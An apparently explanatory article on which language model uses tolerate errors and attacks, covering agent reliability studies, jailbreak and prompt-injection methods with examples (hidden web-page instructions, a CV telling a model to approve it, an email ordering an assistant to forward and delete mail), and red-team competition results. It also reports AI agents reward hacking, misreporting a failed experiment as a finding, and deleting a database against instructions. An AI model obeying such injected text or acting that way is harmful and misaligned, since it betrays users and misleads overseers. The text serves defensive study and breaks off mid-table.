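# Which uses of language models can tolerate errors and attacks, and which cannot

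## What does it mean for a use of a language model to tolerate failure?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Developers train language models on very large collections of writing, then train them further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The surrounding software carries out the command the model wrote and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

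Language models make mistakes, and nobody can list in advance which inputs will cause them. Some uses can tolerate these mistakes. An application that suggests pet names can be wrong half the time and still please its customers, but a program that pays bills cannot.

The same input can also give different outputs. The software usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but often they don't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum, and that order varies with how many requests a server is handling at once. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that a large open model gave 80 different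 answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so variation is not in itself a mistake. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that server load no longer affected it, all 1,000 responses matched. This change doesn't correct the model's mistakes, so a request that gets a wrong answer will get the same wrong answer every time.

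### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers built dependable systems from unreliable parts long before language models existed, and their terms are useful here too. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures, which people often treat as the same thing. A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is wrong service delivered outside the system. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never become failures.

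A system can contain a fault that causes an error and still not fail. Suppose a company reads invoices with a model that sometimes swaps digits in one typeface. This fault, left over from training, has no effect until a supplier uses that typeface. Then the model reads a total of 1,540 as 1,450, and the company's records hold an error. Before any payment, an ordinary program adds up the separate lines of the invoice, which the model read correctly, and gets 1,540. Because the totals disagree, the program sends the invoice to a clerk, who corrects the error, and the supplier receives the right sum.

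Avizienis and colleagues point out that the failure of a component is a fault for the larger system that contains it. The misread total was a failure of the model but only a fault within the payment system. A model's error rate is therefore not enough to predict how often a product that uses the model will fail.

Whether an error affects the service depends on the structure of the system, especially its redundancy, and on whether the service ever uses the part that is wrong. The invoice had redundancy because it in effect stated its total twice. A summary of a long report may contain a false date that no reader needs. It also helps if something signals the error. Language models are poor at this, since their wrong answers usually sound as fluent as their right ones, so the signal generally has to come from elsewhere, as it did from the adding-up program.

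Avizienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, so a dependable system can still fail sometimes. Similarly, a use of a language model is fault-tolerant if it still does its job at acceptable cost when the model is sometimes wrong.

### Accidents and attacks

The faults discussed so far are accidental, so their frequency depends on the ordinary distribution of inputs. If one invoice in a thousand uses the awkward typeface, at most about one in a thousand will go wrong because of it. An attacker, however, searches for an input that fails and then reuses it. A dishonest supplier who learned about the typeface would print every invoice in it and choose sums that paid more when their digits were swapped. The one-in-a-thousand figure would still be correct across all the company's invoices, but it would not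 predict how often that supplier's invoices go wrong.

Computer security developed around the difference between random errors and deliberate attacks. *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham's paper on the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other, compared designing these exchanges to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The security writer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted this with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only random errors.

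The classic defence against random errors is redundancy. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong one time in ten. We can ask each question three times and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two runs are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. If all three runs are wrong on the same questions, the error rate stays at 10%.

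The benefit of redundancy depends on how independent the failures are. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, consider two versions of a program that each fail once in a thousand demands. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together once in a million demands, but they write that claims of such independence are rarely if ever correct. In experiments, versions written by different teams still tended to fail together, so pairs were much less reliable than independence would imply, although on average considerably more reliable than a single version.

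As a rough rule, asking a language model the same question again can catch mistakes that vary with random sampling, but not mistakes the model makes every time. Catching those requires a checker with different weaknesses. When copies of a model, or similar models, fail together because they share a weakness, the failures are called correlated failures.

An attack pushes the correlation between failures towards its worst case, because the attacker deliberately picks an input that causes failure. Someone who can defeat one copy of a defence can usually defeat a second. Using a different model may not help either. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that some attacks work across many separate requests ("universal" attacks) and some work on models other than the one they were developed on ("transferable" attacks). Averaging is also less effective against attacks. When a model scores a thousand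 product reviews, accidental mistakes in both directions largely cancel, but mistakes planted by an attacker all shift the average in the same direction.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that redundancy and probability are useful against attackers. The owner of a system does not know when the next new attack will succeed, and probability is the right tool for that uncertainty. Spare servers help against someone who only wants to knock one out, and layers of defence help if each is strong where the others are weak. But a low error rate in ordinary use does not imply a low error rate under attack. The software developer Simon Willison (2022) argues in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* that a filter that works 99% of the time is no good for security, because attackers will find the remaining 1%.

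### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to provide help or content its developers trained it to refuse. NIST describes two common methods. One makes the model's training goals conflict. For example, the user tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic yes, which makes a refusal less likely to follow. The other phrases the request in a form that the model can understand from its general training but that its safety training did not cover.

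Prompt injection is a different attack, although it can use the same tricks. The attacker gets their own instructions into the model's input. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A developer writes an instruction such as "translate this into French", the software adds the user's text to it, and that text contains a competing instruction. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) got such a translator to answer in eighteenth-century pirate English.

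In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker needs no access to the system, and the victim is someone other than the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and showed that the attack worked on real products. In one demonstration, they hid instructions on a web page that Microsoft's Bing Chat could read while the user viewed it. The chatbot followed the instructions to find out the user's name and offer a link that would send the name to the attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate whose CV contains invisible instructions for the model to approve it for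 interview.

A language model can obey instructions in a CV because it receives the developer's instructions, the recruiter's question and the CV as one stream of tokens, and processes all of it by predicting what comes next. Older software had a related problem called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands in the database language SQL into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for untrusted text. Greshake and colleagues compare having a model read untrusted text under these conditions to running a stranger's program.

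Developers can label some of the text as data and train models to prioritize the developers' instructions. Both measures make attacks harder, but they don't enforce a boundary, because the model has only learned a tendency to respect the labels. NIST traces many of these weaknesses to the lack of separation between instructions and data, and compares them to SQL injection. David C thinks this comparison is dangerous because it leads programmers to expect an equivalent fix, which may never exist. He therefore advises limiting what a successful injection can do, and accepting that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

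### Robust models and robust uses

That advice shifts the focus from the model to how it is used. A use is adversarially robust if its losses stay acceptable when someone deliberately feeds the model hostile input, even if the model itself isn't robust enough to resist that input.

A model can be easy to fool even when fooling it does little harm. In a story game that a model narrates, a player may type that the dragon guarding the treasure surrendered yesterday, and the model may well continue the story as if that were true. This spoils only the player's own adventure and does almost no harm, as long as the game shows its text to nobody else and has no access to anything valuable. Willison says much the same of the pirate translator, whose only audience was the person who had tampered with it, and contrasts it with an assistant that can read and send its owner's email. Both programs have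 the same weakness, but a stranger could exploit it in the assistant by emailing an instruction to forward the owner's three most interesting recent messages and then delete them.

Conversely, a use can be fragile even if the model resists nearly every attack, because the one attack that succeeds could empty a bank account. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much damage a success would do. Willison accepts that a defence that works 95% of the time may be good enough for some applications.

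### Low stakes, catastrophes and viability

Stakes are how much harm a single failure can do, including harm that cannot be undone. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) distinguished low-stakes situations from others to split a research problem into manageable parts, but the distinction is useful well beyond that purpose. A situation is low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long period counts, and high-stakes if a few decisions, or even one, can do something irreversible.

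Christiano also states the idea mathematically. Let *T* be the number of decisions a system makes, *ρ* the largest loss any one decision can cause, and *k* the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain the system on the results. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always behaved as intended, on the order of *ρk*√*T*. The average loss per decision is then on the order of *ρk*/√*T*, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. For example, if a bad decision costs at most $1 and retraining lags by 100 decisions, then, ignoring constant factors, the system loses about $100,000 over a million decisions, or ten cents per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, the average falls to one cent. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for simpler learning problems, but for neural networks Christiano offers only an informal argument that something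 similar should hold.

The product *ρk* is the damage that a system can do before anyone corrects it, whether the cause is an error or an attack. Littlewood and Strigini observe that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until somebody closes it, so small individual losses protect an operator only if the operator notices and reacts quickly. When *ρ* is a bankruptcy or a death, the formula gives no reason to tolerate failure at any realistic *T*. Christiano also warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small decisions, none of which people understand.

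Avizienis and colleagues also grade failures by comparing their harm with the benefit of correct service. A minor failure does about as much harm as correct service does good, so a few successes make up for it. A catastrophic failure does harm that is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit, or that nobody can sensibly compare with it. In the strictest sense, a failure is catastrophic when its harm is so severe or irreversible that no number of successes makes up for it.

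A viable deployment has to pass two tests. Its expected benefit must exceed its expected losses plus the cost of checking the model's work, and everyone exposed to it must be able to absorb its worst credible loss. The second test is needed because a deployment with an excellent average result can still produce a single loss that ends the business. It covers everyone exposed because testing only the operator would miss losses that fall on customers or bystanders, who may have no share in the benefit.

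## How often do language models fail when nobody is attacking them?

Developers usually report an average success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with known answers. An average can hide whether failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs on ten office tasks. The first always completes eight of the tasks and always fails the other two, so its operator can give those two to a person. The second fails one run in five on every task, so its operator can't predict which runs will fail.

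### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, devised measures that distinguish such agents. They took their categories from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers divide reliability into several properties. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still performs well when a tool breaks or a user rewords the request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its actual success. Safety, in the study's narrow sense, covers how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm that does. The study leaves out deliberate attacks, which the next section covers.

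Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier work had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the researchers used only the 26 that had passed a check. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tested the agents with five paraphrases of each instruction, with changed data formats, and with artificial faults, such as failed logins, injected with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

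To measure consistency of outcomes, let *p*ₜ be the share of runs of task *t* that succeed, and let *T* be the number of tasks. The score is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The first office agent therefore scores 1. The second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, although its average success rate is the same. If its runs are independent, the second agent will succeed at least once in five attempts on 99.97% of tasks, which is useful to someone who can pick out the good attempt. But it will succeed in all five on only 33% of tasks, which matters to someone who needs the job done properly every time.

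Rabanser and colleagues found that over two years of new models, success rates rose greatly but reliability improved only slightly. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, possibly because GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to go wrong. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways and use a different one each time. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so the variation in those models came from sources such as the rounding effects described earlier. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so ordinary random sampling also affected their results.

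The agents handled most of the artificial faults and format changes well. Rewording the instruction hurt their performance more, and some models were much more sensitive to it than others. This is a problem for customer service, where one person may ask to "cancel my subscription" and another to "end my plan".

Recent models are more predictable in one respect: they are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches their success rate more closely. But calibration alone isn't enough to identify which answers need checking. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence scores can't be used to separate good runs from bad. The ability to separate them, called discrimination, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

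The newest models also broke fewer rules. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common kind was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score, but exclude safety. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, on a scale where the worst violations count as 1. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and does something disastrous in the other 1% gets 0.99, and including that score would raise almost any average. They therefore treat safety as a separate constraint that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores.

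They also recommend requiring more reliability from systems that have more autonomy. Unreliability in a coding assistant takes up some of the programmer's time when the programmer reviews its suggestions (a later section covers how well such review works), but the mistakes of an agent acting alone take effect directly. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

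The study has several limits, most of them stated in the paper. Its two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do, and each model ran with only one design of surrounding software per benchmark. A language model judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. Other researchers could reasonably choose different measures or weights. The samples are also too small to reveal rare failures. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs, and even if none had a violation, the true rate could plausibly be 2%. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest available, so the results are better evidence of the slow trend than of the current level.

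### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how an agent's chance of success depends on the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an agent attempt each task six times. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

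A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. Trying again could help only with the tasks on which it varied. An operator who knew which tasks were in each group could use the model with confidence on some jobs and keep it away from others, but the horizon alone doesn't show which tasks those are.

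Many deployments need far better odds than 80%, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the length of task a model can complete with one failure in a hundred. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to time people accurately on very short tasks. A few broken tasks would also distort the result, since even a perfect agent could not reach 99% if design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow much like the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are similar. That is a reasonable guess about growth, but operators still don't know how long the 99% horizon is.

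*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

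The models did worse on the parts of METR's November tests that called for judgment. When asked to design new evaluations of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well where a program can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence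 of how well a model does on that kind of work.

### Success rates on real work

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas an employee's task often depends on earlier conversations or unwritten knowledge. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

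OpenAI was one of two developers that published figures in autumn 2026 on how agents perform for their own staff. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main numbers. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

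These rates are estimates, and OpenAI cautions that they may reflect changes in the tasks its researchers delegated as well as changes in the models. If researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved, the figures understate the improvement. The results also depend heavily on human help. In a September report in the same series, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

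The writer Ramez Naam thinks the new data refute forecasts that extend METR's trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated 80% horizons on real work from OpenAI's figures and from comparable ones that Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. He compared these with the horizons predicted from the same models' benchmark scores. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. A separate estimate put the horizon of the best models of 1 September at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

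Naam lists three objections from critics in an addendum. One is that he derived the predicted horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks and may not be the right measure for this purpose. A different measure would change the ratios but not the internal success rates. Another objection is that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of those at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, as Naam complains, so nobody outside the company can settle the point.

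The objection that some tasks were impossible is stronger against the 80% figure. If a fifth of all requests were impossible for anyone, no agent could do better than 80% at any task length, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero even if it completed everything else. Missing context and badly worded requests have a similar effect, since they cause failures on short tasks as well as long ones. This may help explain how agents that complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks can have an 80% horizon of minutes. A forecaster would want to exclude impossible requests, but an operator has to count them, because an agent that reports success on an impossible request has failed.

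Naam disputes forecasts of AI progress, and his ratios depend on a chain of estimates. The simpler lesson for deployment, supported by both METR's own caveats and OpenAI's numbers, is that a success rate on tidy, checkable tasks overstates how often a model will succeed on untidy ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reached a similar result by giving models its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Graders compared the output with a list of requirements that human work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the October round met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still consider this a failure, because an editor would reject or revise such work from a person, and the missing third may contain the hardest parts. One model, GPT-6 Astra,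 ran a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This gives some support to the idea that Anthropic is ahead on real work, and it shows that buyers may learn little from a benchmark tie. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious handicap for a system that has to check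 itself. Models can succeed at narrower jobs. Epoch had already removed basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### False statements and cheating

Some failures are hallucinations, in which a model states something false as if it were true. The hallucination rate seems to be falling, at least on benchmarks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Argon 53 points on its index of model ability, against 30 for Google's previous large model, and its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the gain partly to fewer hallucinations. An index score can't be converted into a number of false statements per hundred answers, and that number would vary with the subject and the obscurity of the questions. A business that depends on factual accuracy therefore has to measure it on its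 own questions.

Other failures have little to do with ability. An agent may pass a test without doing the work, for example by altering the test. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent exploits the way it is scored.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, drawing on users' reactions, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what people are asking for. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit Epoch's finding that the model did much worse on real work than its benchmark scores suggest.

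Cheating makes other success rates less trustworthy, because a cheat can be counted as a success. METR searches its agents' runs for signs of cheating and has several people review the suspicious ones before it publishes a time horizon. An operator who relies only on an automatic test will count some cheats as finished work.

### How errors add up over many steps

An agent's task may involve hundreds of steps, so even a small error rate per step can matter. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing 100 steps is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

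METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, but the same assumptions give a rough idea of it. If fatal errors occur at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of almost nine hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and the assumptions behind them are often wrong.

Errors are rarely independent. If an agent failed every step of 1% of tasks and no steps of the other 99%, its success rate per step would still be 99%, but it would complete 99% of tasks instead of the 37% expected from 100 independent steps. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks partly fit this pattern, since it always solved a third of them and never solved another third.

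An agent can still complete a task after making an error if it repairs the error. A coding agent that writes a faulty line, for example, can run the program, read the error message and correct the line. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs none of them, its chance of completing 100 steps is 37%. If it repairs half of its errors, the chance rises to about 61%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to about 90%. An agent that is good at repair can therefore finish long tasks even if it makes many mistakes, and most of the work in a long debugging job is finding and fixing mistakes.

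An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it, and some errors are much easier to notice than others. The faults that Rabanser and colleagues injected, such as failed logins, come with an error message, which helps to explain why the agents handled them so well. GPT-6 Astra's token limit in Epoch's experiment produced no such message. The agent saw the blank answers, misread them, and based its conclusions on them, so the mistake affected every later step. A model's own confidence can't reliably flag such errors when it distinguishes successes from failures as poorly as it did on GAIA.

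Some errors also can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Noticing such a deletion one step later doesn't help unless somebody has kept a copy.

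## How often can an attacker make them fail?

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tried to bring a model's failures close to zero even when people were searching for them. In the test, a language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and any sentence in which a character was injured counted as a catastrophe. Failures could do no real harm, and people without special training could easily recognize them.

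A second model, called a classifier, scored each new sentence, and the software discarded any that looked injurious. The researchers improved the classifier through adversarial training. They paid contractors to write injurious sentences that the classifier accepted, added these to its training data and trained it again. They also set the threshold so cautiously that the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the first model could write another sentence.

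Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 20 to 44 minutes without help and from 13 to 26 minutes when software suggested wording changes. The remaining failures were milder, with injuries more often implied than described. But the training did not eliminate failures, and hiring a contractor for an hour costs little.

On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences both before and after adversarial training. A test on ordinary stories alone would not have shown that the training doubled the time attackers needed to beat the classifier.

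### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

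Two of these defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the request after the untrusted material. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. An automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a competition, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

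Nasr and colleagues assumed, as security researchers normally do, that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They examined whether an attacker could beat each defence, but not what resources that would take. They also tested each defence alone, whereas commercial products usually combine several. Their results are therefore strong evidence against relying on fixed tests, but don't predict how often a criminal would beat a particular product.

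Jailbreaks also work more often when the attacker keeps trying. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo got past the refusals of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. A test that sends each harmful request only once would have missed most of that weakness.

### A public competition

The security company Gray Swan worked with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes to run a public test of indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, competing for $40,000 in prizes. In each scenario, an agent was doing an ordinary job, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and the participant controlled one piece of the material it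 read. To win, the participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to conceal the action from the user.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The roughly 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 therefore produced about 60 successes, across 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Against every model, successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

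More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its attack success rate was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on how a developer trains its models than on how capable the models are.

The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Of these, the 44 that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. For example, none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

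An attack that gets past a strong model will often get past a weaker one that checks its work, even if a different company made the weaker model. These correlated failures limit the value of using one model to guard another.

The competition was easier than most real attacks in that participants saw the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker usually has to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance to influence the agent. But the rates average over all participants, and a few skilled people probably had a disproportionate effect on the results, so an expert could expect to do better than the average.

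### How the rates changed in 2026

During 2026, developers made their models much harder to attack, partly by training them against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model built only to attack other models and trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT‑Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting and still completing their task, so each side had to improve as the other did.

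On OpenAI's own copy of the competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. It also got a working agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The Sol version fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI also checked that this robustness did not come merely from refusing more legitimate requests, and reports that the model's normal abilities were unaffected.

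GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. The benchmark uses indirect injections, so the difference in attack type may explain part of the gap from 0.05%. The gap also fits Redwood's finding that adversarial training improves resistance to attacks similar to those used in training.

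Claude Opus 5 did better on the same benchmark. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% within 15 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. With a set of safeguards called auto mode, no attempt succeeded. Auto mode scans incoming material for injected instructions and separately blocks actions that look dangerous. Such defences outside the model are discussed in a later section.

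### The same model against newer attacks

Gray Swan updates its benchmark as attackers find new methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results on a larger set of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attackers' success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15, the best result on the benchmark. The rate for the best model from another developer was 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

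The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, although the model was the same. Most of the difference probably came from the new scenarios and attacks. In the newer test, Anthropic's filters could also pass some requests to an older model, but Anthropic found that this did not weaken robustness on this benchmark.

A stronger attacker made a much larger difference. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from its successes and failures. In September, an older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts to hijack Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios. A new version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Scanning the incoming material for injections cut the rate to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

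Anthropic describes this test as highly permissive. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios that it used for the test, and Shade had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers seldom know their target so well, and they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly, so there is good reason not to expect a 91% success rate in practice. But this is a weaker reason to trust the low rates, since an attacker who wants something valuable enough may build a copy of the target and practise on it. GPT-Red, for example, tested its attacks on a simulation before beating the vending machine.

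Claude Fable 5.1 also did badly against the new version of Shade, which succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. However, the product has a filter that passes requests that look like hacking to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Claude Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success, though its true rate could be higher than zero because the filter had removed the requests that looked most like hacking. A safeguard against one kind of misuse can therefore make a product more vulnerable to another, and a model's rate applies to a product only if that model answers the requests.

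### What repeated attempts do

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For example, an attacker with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The table compares this formula's predictions with the results on Gray Swan's benchmark.

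| Model and date of results | Measured, 1 attempt | Formula, 15 attempts | Measured, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
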